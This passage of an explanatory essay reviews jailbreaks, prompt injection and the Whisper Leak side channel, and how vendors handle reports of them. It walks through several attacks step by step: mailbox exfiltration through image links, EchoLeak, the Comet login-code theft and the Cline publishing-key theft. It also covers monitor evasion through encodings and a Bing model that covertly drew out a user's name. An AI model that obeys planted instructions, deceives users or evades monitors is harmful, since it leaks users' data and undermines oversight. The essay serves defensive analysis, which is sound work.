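The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter has much less computing power than the model. Companies could avoid that condition by using a filter as powerful as the model, but they would pay for the extra computing on every message. The theorem shows that there are models that no such filter can protect, but a particular commercial model might be unable to solve the puzzle, or might solve it and still refuse the request. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for prompt filters much weaker than the model, but it doesn't establish how well they work against the attacks people actually use. Companies could also check the model's answer, though the paper describes a setting in which that is computationally infeasible.

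Attackers can exploit the same gap without cryptography. The UK AI Security Institute points out that an attacker and a capable model can converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not understand. Upgrading a model but not its monitor can therefore make the model easier to attack.

### Several defences at once

Since no single defence is reliable, developers combine them. They still train the model to refuse, now with newer methods such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment. They add classifiers, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are separate models that read the conversation as it happens and stop it if it looks harmful. A classifier on the output is useful even when the prompt is bizarre, because an answer that helps the attacker usually has to be readable. Some companies also watch accounts for signs of misuse and ban the users responsible,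 which makes it harder to try hundreds of prompts until one works. Developers also look for new universal jailbreaks, sometimes by paying outsiders, and use them to improve the other defences.

All of these are mitigations, and in 2023 Zou and colleagues expected one of them, classifiers, to add little. They wrote that detectors had "universally failed" in image recognition because attacking the detector and the model together was as easy as attacking the model alone. An early test supported them. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a model that judges whether content is safe. Later the same day, Kolter's team ran their search on it and found text that made it label anything safe. Meta replied that it had not designed the tool to withstand such attacks. Llama Guard was an easy target because anyone could download it and run the search on it, whereas a company can keep its own classifier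 on its servers.

Later tests suggest that layered defences make attacks much harder. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks in two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. A universal jailbreak here is any attack, suffix or not, that works across a range of malicious requests to one model. All the requests in this test concerned biological misuse. The experts broke the first system in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new attack. The institute credits the new layers of safeguards and the companies' greater effort to find and deal with universal jailbreaks. The companies introduced these measures together, so the test cannot show how much each contributed.

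The comparison covers only two systems, and biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the institute, gave jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies also said open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The times differ between subjects partly because a classifier built to recognise talk of dangerous pathogens does not detect fraud. Subjects with few legitimate uses are also easier to protect, because a strict filter there inconveniences fewer people.

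Despite the progress, the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Seven hours of work is feasible for a determined expert, although the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. More capable models will not close the gap by themselves. In a public contest, differences in the models' general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. The effort each company had put into its defences mattered most.

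### Hundreds of jailbreaks, and some attackers outside the laboratory

Evidence from 2026 is just as uneven. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), they reported that research by one of them had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models (the most advanced available). The attacks combined simple techniques that were already public. Ten techniques, for example, form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so a developer who blocks ten techniques one at a time may still face many combinations it has never tested.

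Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, to help with cyberattacks. Narrower jailbreaks can matter too. An alleged one led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5.

Criminals have also used jailbreaks, whereas evidence of real Spectre attacks is scarce. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Russian cybercriminals have used them, and that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack plans. A jailbreak is far easier to use than a Spectre attack because it works from an ordinary chat window. These reports show that people try to misuse models this way, but not how much the answers helped. A group that is already making bombs may gain less from a chatbot than the headlines imply.

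### Can a developer repair a reported jailbreak quickly?

Google argues that jailbreaks can't be fixed through the process it uses for ordinary software flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the company considers jailbreak disclosure programmes the wrong solution because fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google asks users to report bad answers through its products instead.

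Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. They name no method and give no measurements, but the claim is plausible. Suppose a researcher reports that asking in verse gets a model to answer questions about pathogens. The developer can have a model rewrite several hundred known harmful requests as poems, add several hundred harmless poems about biology, and train the classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier would then probably recognise harmful poems it had never seen. Retraining a small classifier is also much quicker than retraining the main model.

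But the underlying model would still answer the poems without the classifier, and an attacker could switch to another style or combine verse with something else. By the standard used for processors, the developer has mitigated one variant. Google is right that removing the cause is a long-term problem, since nobody knows how to do it, but individual reports still deserve attention. Updates against particular Spectre variants were worth having even though they left the cause in place. The growth from 10 minutes to 7 hours suggests that the same kind of work is worthwhile for language models, though part of the gain came from other defences.

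Both sides also have an interest in the answer. Google's position spares it from handling a stream of reports, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave do the kind of testing that produces those reports. They want an independent body to publish how often researchers jailbreak each model and how long the developer takes to respond. It would be just as useful to know how long each repair lasts before someone finds a way round it. Quick repairs are very useful if attackers typically need months to do that, but Google's scepticism is more reasonable if they need only an afternoon.

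## Prompt injection, 2022–2026

In a jailbreak, the user wants the model to misbehave, whereas in prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something that the user's assistant will read, and the user is usually the victim.

### A hostile e-mail

Joseph Thacker earns rewards from companies by reporting flaws in their products. His *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* describes an attack on an assistant that can read its user's mailbox and answer questions about it.

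1. The attacker sends the user an e-mail. Below the greeting, a note addressed to AI systems asks them to display a picture with every summary of the mailbox, and to write the summary, including any login code, into the picture's web address.
2. The user later asks the assistant to summarise the mailbox, so the e-mail enters the model's input together with the user's request.
3. The model writes the summary and adds the picture, as the note asked.
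4. The user's browser tries to load the picture from the attacker's server. The request contains the full address, so the summary and the login code appear in the attacker's records.

The user did not click on anything. Simon Willison, the programmer who introduced the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, calls the conditions for this kind of theft the "lethal trifecta": the assistant has access to private data, reads text from strangers, and has some way to send data out.

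An assistant that can take actions can cause harm without leaking anything. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of Atlas, a browser in which a model clicks and types on the user's behalf. The testers' e-mail contained instructions for the model to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the model sent the resignation letter instead.

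The markers that developers put between parts of the input don't prevent this. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in 2026 that models judge the source of a text more by its style than by its markers. In an example Willison relates, a user asks for a guide to making cocaine and mentions wearing a green shirt. The user then adds a paragraph, written like a model's private reasoning, claiming that the rules allow such help to anyone wearing green. Some models complied. When the researchers rewrote their attacks to keep the meaning but lose the style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Anyone can imitate a style, unlike the kernel's permission marks on a processor, which ordinary programs cannot forge.

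### A deputy that can always be confused

Prompt injection looked familiar to web developers. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) compared it to SQL injection, an attack on websites that keep their data in a database. A vulnerable site inserts whatever a visitor types into a command written in the database language SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a name field can change the command and copy the whole database.

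SQL injection can be fixed with parameterised queries. The site sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text and sends the text separately, so the database never runs that text as a command, whatever it contains.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued that a language model doesn't separate instructions from data, because it only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, mark the data or try to detect attacks, but all of these methods impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one.

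David C proposed comparing the model to a confused deputy instead, meaning a program with wide powers that someone with fewer powers tricks into acting for them. For example, a clerk with keys to every filing cabinet might fetch the payroll for a visitor who is not allowed to see it, because the visitor handed in a request slip. The office can prevent this by having the clerk check who signed each slip. A language model cannot reliably check who its instructions come from, so he calls it "inherently confusable".

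A developer can fix a SQL injection flaw by repairing the query, but David C advises developers to assume that someone will fool the model with prompt injection, to limit what the model can then do, and to watch for failed attempts. He says a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

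His argument is about current models and leaves open whether someone could build one with a separate channel for instructions. He says only that there is "a good chance" that no complete remedy will come. His advice doesn't depend on that prediction, because companies are already building products on models that lack such a channel. SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases. Better habits followed a decade of break-ins, and he fears the same pattern with language models.

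### A flaw that became public before anyone could defend against it

In the first known report of prompt injection, made privately on 3 May 2022, the security company Preamble told OpenAI that text submitted to its GPT-3 model for classification could override the instructions that came with it. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble sent more examples the next day and ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May.

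Others then found the flaw and published it. In September, Riley Goodside showed on Twitter how a malicious input could change a model's behaviour (Selvi, *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2022). By 15 September, Twitter users had taken over a bot that the site Remoteli.io ran on GPT-3 and were making it repeat whatever they liked (AI Incident Database, *Incident 352*). Preamble released its report on 22 September because the flaw was in the news and people were already using it, as its researcher Jon Cefalu explained the next day in a comment under Schneier's *Prompt Injection/Extraction Attacks against AI Systems* (2022).

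Preamble had kept the flaw secret for 142 days, and attacks still worked on GPT-3 at the end of that time. Only Preamble knew enough to warn the developers who were building products on the model, and it did not warn them.

At first the usual attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al., 2023) showed that an attacker could instead plant instructions where a model would find them. The researchers called this indirect prompt injection and tested it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open. They hid instructions in a page telling the model to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. The model asked one of the researchers, who was posing as a journalist, about work and pen names. It then offered a link to a secret online community, with the name encoded in the address. The researchers hadn't told it to use these tactics.

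The researchers also built a mock e-mail assistant, and a hostile message made it forward that message to everyone in the address book. Many of the attacks worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left their spelling mistakes in the prompts to show how little skill was needed. Bing Chat blocked certain jailbreaks when a user typed them but accepted the same text from a web page.

Greshake and colleagues told OpenAI and Microsoft about their attacks, but called it "a grey area" whether this was a completely undiscovered vulnerability, since people already knew that prompts steer models. They had found a new way to deliver the prompts, and they expected a clear-cut defence to be difficult at the least. They published the attacks to encourage research, and avoided planting any on public pages.

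No embargo covered prompt injection as a class after September 2022, so vendors never released their defences together. Companies put models into search engines, office software and browsers while the flaw was public and unsolved. But a small company could read the same papers as Microsoft, whereas Joyent learned of Meltdown from the news. Researchers could also test one another's defences openly, which the Linux developers working on Spectre could not do. As with the adversarial suffixes of 2023, developers had no defence that a longer embargo would have let them finish.

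### EchoLeak and Comet

Companies and researchers continued to use private reports for particular attacks on particular products. One of the best documented attacks is EchoLeak, which targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and documents. Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim published the details in June, after Microsoft had addressed the flaw.

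*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that required the attacker to send only one e-mail. The attack got past several defences in turn, including a classifier that Microsoft had built to detect injected instructions and a filter that removed suspicious links. Copilot could then send internal data out of the company without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft listed the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. It said it had fully mitigated the flaw on its own servers and that customers did not need to act, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

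EchoLeak was handled much like an ordinary bug, with a private report, a repair and then publication over about five months. But the repair closed only one route. Willison (2025) recognised EchoLeak as a longer version of an attack that researchers had already used on about a dozen products. In May 2026 he described another route in Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could contain images whose web addresses leaked data, much as in Thacker's example. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy showed that hidden text in a Word document could make Copilot copy the same text into each new document it helped to write, so the attack spread by itself. Microsoft had 144 days to prepare, and Willison found no mitigation that covered all attacks of this type.

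Perplexity had more trouble repairing its Comet browser, whose assistant can summarise a page and operate other tabs. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib put instructions in a Reddit comment, behind a tag that hides text until a reader clicks on it. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the assistant looked up the user's e-mail address in their Perplexity account and requested a one-time login code. It read the code in the user's open Gmail tab, then posted the address and code in a reply on Reddit, where the attacker could use them to take over the account.

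They reported this on 25 July 2025. Perplexity released a fix two days later, but the researchers found the next day that it was incomplete. The flaw appeared to be fixed on 13 August, and they published on 20 August. Further tests then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated attacks of this kind, so they reported it again.

Testing an ordinary patch can show that the faulty code is gone. Here, the researchers could only try the wordings they had thought of, and when those failed, it showed little about whether others would work. Chaikin and Sahib worked for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building its own assistant, so they had a commercial reason to publicise Comet's problems. But their dated account is detailed, and the problem went beyond Comet. In October they found that Comet's assistant would also follow text hidden in screenshots. Sahib later wrote in *Prompt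 injections in agentic browsers* that further disclosures had shown the whole industry to be at risk.

Vendors don't always agree that such reports describe a flaw. When other researchers reported an attack on Comet that began with a malicious link, Perplexity allegedly saw "no security impact" and marked the reports "not applicable", according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*.

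### A weakness, or a vulnerability?

In security, a weakness is a type of flaw, and a vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific product that an attacker can use. Thacker argues that prompt injection is usually only the means of delivery, and that the vulnerability is whatever the application then lets the model do. In his e-mail example, the application should not load pictures from unknown addresses automatically. If the assistant leaks data by sending an e-mail, the application should ask the user first, and if it does so by visiting a web address, the application should allow only addresses that the user supplied. Each repair is in ordinary code and works no matter how the attacker words the message.

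The distinction matters when companies sort bug reports. Thacker complains that they reject one report as a duplicate of another because both mention prompt injection, although the two flaws need different fixes. Under his scheme, a report might be titled "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent" and would go to the programmers who can fix that flaw.

Thacker himself gives the best reply. Suppose a company uses a model to read security logs and raise the alarm, and an intruder writes a log entry that tells the model to ignore the break-in. Developers can't prevent this by removing a dangerous permission, because the harm is the missing alarm. A person could check every log entry, but then the company would not need the model. Thacker puts such cases at about 5% of the total and says developers can only reduce the risk and accept what remains.

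The 5% is his estimate, based on experience with the kind of bug that companies pay for. It is probably too low for products whose main output is information. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to summarise search results wrongly, to leave out The New York Times as a source, and to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Restricting permissions does not prevent such attacks, because a summariser must be allowed to summarise.

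Thacker's scheme is better for sorting reports and assigning repairs, but it is a poor guide to the total risk because the same weakness will keep producing vulnerabilities wherever a developer connects a model to something new.

### Training models to resist

Model developers have put most of their effort into making the model itself harder to fool. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds, to train a language model to find attacks on Atlas. This attacker drafts an injection, and a simulator shows it how the browsing agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning. The attacker revises the draft several times. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the attacks that worked. It says the attacker found strategies that human testers had missed, but it published no success rates with the claim.

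Training a model on more attacks does not always make it more resistant to new ones. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared two automated attack tools on a small open model, as reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies. In the worst case, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks followed the attacker's instructions in 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 for the other copy. PISmith's attacks were apparently thousands of rewordings of a few tricks. Simple attacks had already succeeded on all 40 tasks, so these rates are far higher than they would be in ordinary use.

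The same researchers built a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trained models to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks on these models succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their attacks over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

Many published defences have looked strong only because their tests used a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adapted attacks to a dozen published defences, most of which failed. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, measured how long simple defences last against an attacker that learns. They gave a model three secret codes in its instructions. A second model, posing as a user, tried to extract them with ten attacks per round, keeping and altering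 the attacks that came closest. The table shows when the attacker obtained nearly everything.

| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's message for known patterns and suspicious content | 39 |
| Rules in the instructions, such as never to reveal credentials | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text, with an order to treat it as data | 84 |
| Ranking the instructions above the user's text | 247 |
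| Security rules at both the start and the end | 277 |
| Ordinary code that blocks answers containing the secrets | not in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | not in 500 rounds |

The attacker typically got little or nothing for a long time, then almost everything in a single round. A company that stopped testing the third-from-last defence after 25 rounds would have thought it fairly safe.

Deep and colleagues concluded that only application code can enforce a security boundary. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The application's filter looked for the exact text of the secrets, and so did the scoring. If an attacker had persuaded the model to write a secret backwards, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have recorded no leak. When the team tested the combined defences without the filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything and none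 obtained a complete secret, so several imperfect defences together did much better than any one of them. Most of the team worked for Swept AI, a company that sells such testing. The attacks came from the user rather than from a planted document.

Tests of the newest commercial models look better. In July 2026 Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Claude Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet", citing its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a second model reviews each action before the agent takes it and blocks those that go beyond the user's request. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test the agent on 72 injection scenarios, and all 720 attacks on Anthropic's three newest models failed.

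Willison, who reported these results, wanted independent confirmation. Later in August the researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. It got the agent to unpack an archive and run code that loaded a malicious file from it. In a few runs the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the agent from doing so. One reader objected, and Willison agreed, that this wasn't strictly prompt injection, because the agent never obeyed a planted instruction. The distinction matters little to the computer's owner, but it means that Rehberger's success doesn't contradict the 720 failures.

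OpenAI does not expect training to eliminate prompt injection. In December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its goal was to make attacks more difficult and expensive. The Decoder objected to the comparison in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, since people can learn to spot a scam but only OpenAI can repair its agent. The objection is fair as far as responsibility is concerned. OpenAI advised users to stay logged out of websites where possible and to avoid broad requests, such as dealing with all their e-mail, but such requests are much of what people want an agent for.

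### A 1% chance, repeated

A low success rate can still be a serious problem, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table also shows the effect of making the model ten times as resistant.

| Attempts | 1% chance each | 0.1% chance each |
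|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |

A tenfold improvement makes the attacker do ten times the work, which deters someone who has to write each message by hand but not someone who can automate them.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the figures in the table, as the sudden breakthroughs in the tests by Deep and colleagues show, while one who repeats the same message does worse and may give the attack away. David C recommends logging failed actions because an attacker usually has to practise.

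The same calculation shows how much a test proves when every attack fails. An attack that works once in 250 tries would fail 720 times in a row about 6% of the time. In another case that Willison describes, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to steal a secret from his e-mail assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. An attack that works once in 2,000 tries would fail 6,000 times in a row about 5% of the time. If a million assistants read a web page containing that attack, it would succeed against about 500 of them. Both calculations assume that the test attacks were as good as the ones criminals will use, which nobody can check in advance.

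### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and to limit what it can then do. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger cannot send mail from the user's account, so a model that has read a stranger's e-mail shouldn't be able to either. Chrome's site isolation follows similar reasoning.

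OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which it began offering to personal accounts in June 2026, keeps data from being sent out by limiting the requests ChatGPT can make to outside servers. OpenAI says injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Willison welcomed the design because ordinary code enforces the limits, so no wording can override them. But the mode makes ChatGPT less useful, and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it was meant for people at higher risk. Other users have the weaker protection by default.

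Such limits are only as good as the rules behind them, and three cases from 2026 show how the rules can fall short.

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only an approved list of addresses, which included Anthropic's own. An attacker could make it upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account.
- The e-mail program Superhuman loaded pictures only from trusted addresses, but these included Google's document service. An injected e-mail could send the contents of other e-mails to the attacker's Google form.
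- Claude's chat assistant could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for every letter and told the model to spell out the user's name by following them, and it did.

Superhuman and Anthropic closed the second and third of these gaps by changing ordinary code, which blocked those particular routes. This kind of repair lasts longer than training a model to ignore one more phrasing, although designers may overlook another route.

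A stricter design controls the whole task. David C calls a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, one of the first major publications on this approach. Their system, CaMeL, divides the work between two models and an ordinary program. For example, a user might ask it to find the invoice in Anna's latest e-mail and send it to the accountant.

1. The first model sees the user's request but no e-mails. It writes a short program: open Anna's latest e-mail, extract the invoice, look up the accountant's address in the address book and send the invoice there.
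2. The second model reads Anna's e-mail and extracts the invoice. It has no tools, so it can only hand back data.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from, and before each action it checks a policy, such as one that forbids sending private files to an address taken from a stranger's e-mail.

If someone takes over Anna's account and sends an e-mail with instructions to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the second model may be fooled, but the program has no step that forwards the mailbox and the second model can't add one. This design guarantees that text from outside cannot change which actions the system takes, however persuasive it is. It is the nearest thing in this field to a parameterised query. The guarantee comes from the software around the models, and the models themselves are as easy to confuse as before.

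The guarantee does not cover the data. A hostile e-mail can still make the second model return the wrong invoice or a false summary, so CaMeL would not help Thacker's log reader. Someone also has to write the policies, and loose ones let attacks through, while strict ones block legitimate work or keep asking the user for permission. The design also makes the assistant less useful. When a user says "do whatever the accountant asks in her last message", the first model cannot write the program in advance, because the steps are in the e-mail. The assistant must either refuse such tasks or let outside text choose its actions, which the design is meant to prevent.

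The usual safeguard is to ask the user to approve risky actions, but people are bad at spotting the dangerous ones. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic estimated that auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. It was promoting auto mode at the time, but the low figure for people is plausible, since anyone who gets many permission requests may start approving them out of habit. The test also used an obviously dangerous command, which a clever attacker would avoid.

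### Attacks in the wild

Criminals use prompt injection, although the known damage is small so far. In 2026 Google searched a large public archive of web pages for known patterns of injected text. Many of the matches were articles about prompt injection. The rest included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, tricks to rank higher in searches, helpful guidance for AI systems, and some malicious attacks, SecurityWeek reported. Google left social media for a later study, and a search for known patterns misses well-disguised injections.

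By the summer, the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

The clearest case of real exploitation involves Cline, a programming assistant whose developers used a Claude agent to sort incoming problem reports. The agent read each report's title, and anyone on the internet could submit a report. Adnan Khan found that an attacker could use the title to get the agent to install a package, which would run the attacker's code. The sorting job's permissions looked safe because it had no access to the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. But it shared a store of temporary files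 with the job that had them, and the attacker's code could plant a program there to steal the keys.

Khan reported the flaw privately, but Cline did not act promptly. An anonymous attacker then published an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, an AI agent users had not asked for. The attacker could have installed something much more harmful.

Attackers also place instructions in the add-ons that people install for their agents. Ox Security, a company that sells protection against such add-ons, examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reported that, among the components Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% of the servers that connect agents to outside tools contained injected or manipulated instructions, as did 26% of the "skills", which are packaged instructions for agents. Because these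 percentages cover only flagged components, they do not show how common such add-ons are overall.

Willison predicted that 2026 would bring a disaster comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, involving programming agents, and in August he still hoped to be proved wrong. Rehberger, who drew the same comparison, thinks the lack of a disaster so far is dangerous. NASA's managers grew used to ignoring a safety rule because nothing had gone wrong yet, and he sees companies giving agents more freedom for the same reason.

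## Whisper Leak: one flaw reported to 28 language model providers

Whisper Leak can let someone watching a user's internet connection infer what the user is discussing with a chatbot from the size and timing of the encrypted data. Unlike jailbreaks and prompt injection, it doesn't change what the model reads. Two Microsoft researchers found the flaw and began telling model providers in June 2025. It affected many competing companies at once because it comes from a way of delivering answers that most providers use.

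### How an encrypted answer reveals its topic

Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it so that the user doesn't have to wait for the whole text. Each piece normally crosses the internet in its own packet. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides a packet's contents but not their length, because the encrypted text is as long as the original plus a constant.

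In March 2024 Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts AI models, explained how an eavesdropper could use this. In its example, a model streams the word "portugal" in pieces. The packet with "port" is 95 bytes long and the packet with "ug" is 93, so an observer who subtracts the constant 91 bytes learns that the first piece has four letters and the second has two. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University had trained a language model to guess whole sentences from such lengths. They claimed they could, in ideal conditions, reconstruct 29% of an assistant's answers and infer the topic of 55%. Cloudflare found that accuracy varied widely with other prompts and models, but it still began adding random filler to its own packets.

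The attack in *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) is designed only to recognise the topic, and it works even on some services that send several tokens together.

1. The attacker chooses a topic, asks the service many questions about it and many unrelated questions, and records the size and timing of the packets in each answer.
2. The attacker trains a classifier on these recordings to tell the two groups apart.
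3. The attacker records the victim's encrypted traffic and runs the classifier on it. An internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could do this.

The attack probably works because a model tends to answer similar questions in similar words, which produces similar sequences of packet sizes.

### Testing it on 28 models

The target topic was whether money laundering is legal. McDonald and Bar Or had a language model write 100 versions of the question, then asked every model each version 100 times. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and added extra spaces to the questions so that services would be less likely to reuse a stored answer. They left 20 of the 100 versions out of the classifier's training and used them to test it.

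Their score combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) and recall (the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. The table gives the best result for each model, grouped by the company that hosted it.

| Host | Models tested | Score | Tokens sent at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2 | 99.9–100% | 1 |
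| xAI | 2 | 99.0–99.9% | 1 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 99.0–99.1% | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 98.3–99.4% | 1 |
| Groq | 2 | 97.6–99.7% | 1 |
| Lambda | 2 | 97.7–97.8% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 97.1–98.9% | 1 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 76.9–99.9% | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 91.2% | 6 |
| Google | 3 | 81.9–84.0% | 18–56 |
| Amazon | 2 | 71.2–77.5% | 1–2.2 |

Thirteen models scored 98% or more and 17 scored at least 97%, although the paper's text says 17 exceeded 98%. Classifiers usually did better with packet sizes than with timing. On Mistral Large, the best classifier scored 100% from sizes alone and 64% from timing alone. Sending tokens in groups may have helped protect Google's models, but Alibaba's models scored 99% even though Alibaba grouped tokens, and Amazon's scored lowest even though Amazon grouped almost none.

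McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well the attack would work for mass surveillance, where perhaps one conversation in 10,000 concerns the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an attacker could find 20% of those conversations with no false alarms.

The test was too small to establish this. For four of the 17 models, the projected precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when the attacker tries to find half of the target conversations. One false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the Quora sample, would produce exactly that figure. So "100%" apparently means that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,340 conversations. A classifier that wrongly flags one conversation in 2,340 on average would do the same more than a third of the time, yet in a million conversations it would raise over 400 false alarms, against 20 correct ones.

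McDonald and Bar Or cautioned that these were projections and that real traffic is more varied. They also said a real attacker might do better, because the classifiers kept improving with more recordings and an attacker who watches one person for weeks can combine evidence from many conversations.

### Padding, batching and fake packets

The researchers tested three mitigations. Random padding adds filler of random length to each piece, so the packet's size no longer reveals the token's length. Batching sends several tokens together. Packet injection mixes fake packets in with the real ones. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, which the researchers chose because it was very vulnerable and the mitigations helped it unusually little.

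| Mitigation | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | slightly more data |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | text appears in bursts |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | two to three times the traffic |

The padding result comes from Microsoft's live service, while the researchers simulated the other two by altering recorded traffic. Padding does not hide timing, and the total size of an answer still reveals some information. Batching removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tried, and they could not explain why it helped so little for this model. Fake packets reduced the size-based score from 90% to 72% for xAI's Grok 3 mini, but did not reduce it at all for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

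None of the three removes the leak. Sending packets of equal size at a fixed rate would come much closer, but it wastes bandwidth and slows the text down. A provider could also stop streaming and send each answer whole, but an observer would still see how long the answer was and how long it took, which can reveal details such as the language of a translation. Streaming resembles speculative execution, since giving it up would remove most of the leak but also lose most of the speed that customers notice.

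In its public announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft said that padding had reduced the attack on its Azure cloud service to a level it no longer considered a practical risk. The claim is reasonable for mass surveillance, although the fall from 97.5% to 92.9% sounds small. In the first round of tests, the same model scored 93.4% without padding, and an attacker looking for 20% of the target conversations would have been right about only 1.5% of those flagged. The claim is weaker for a small group of suspects. If one conversation in 100 concerned the topic, as might happen among activists planning a protest, about 60% of the flags would be correct at the same false alarm rate.

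### Four companies act, and others decline or don't answer

McDonald and Bar Or say they notified 28 providers, but that may be a count of models, since they tested 28 models on 11 companies' services. They did notify at least one company outside those 11, because they also thank Meta, whose models other companies hosted in the tests.

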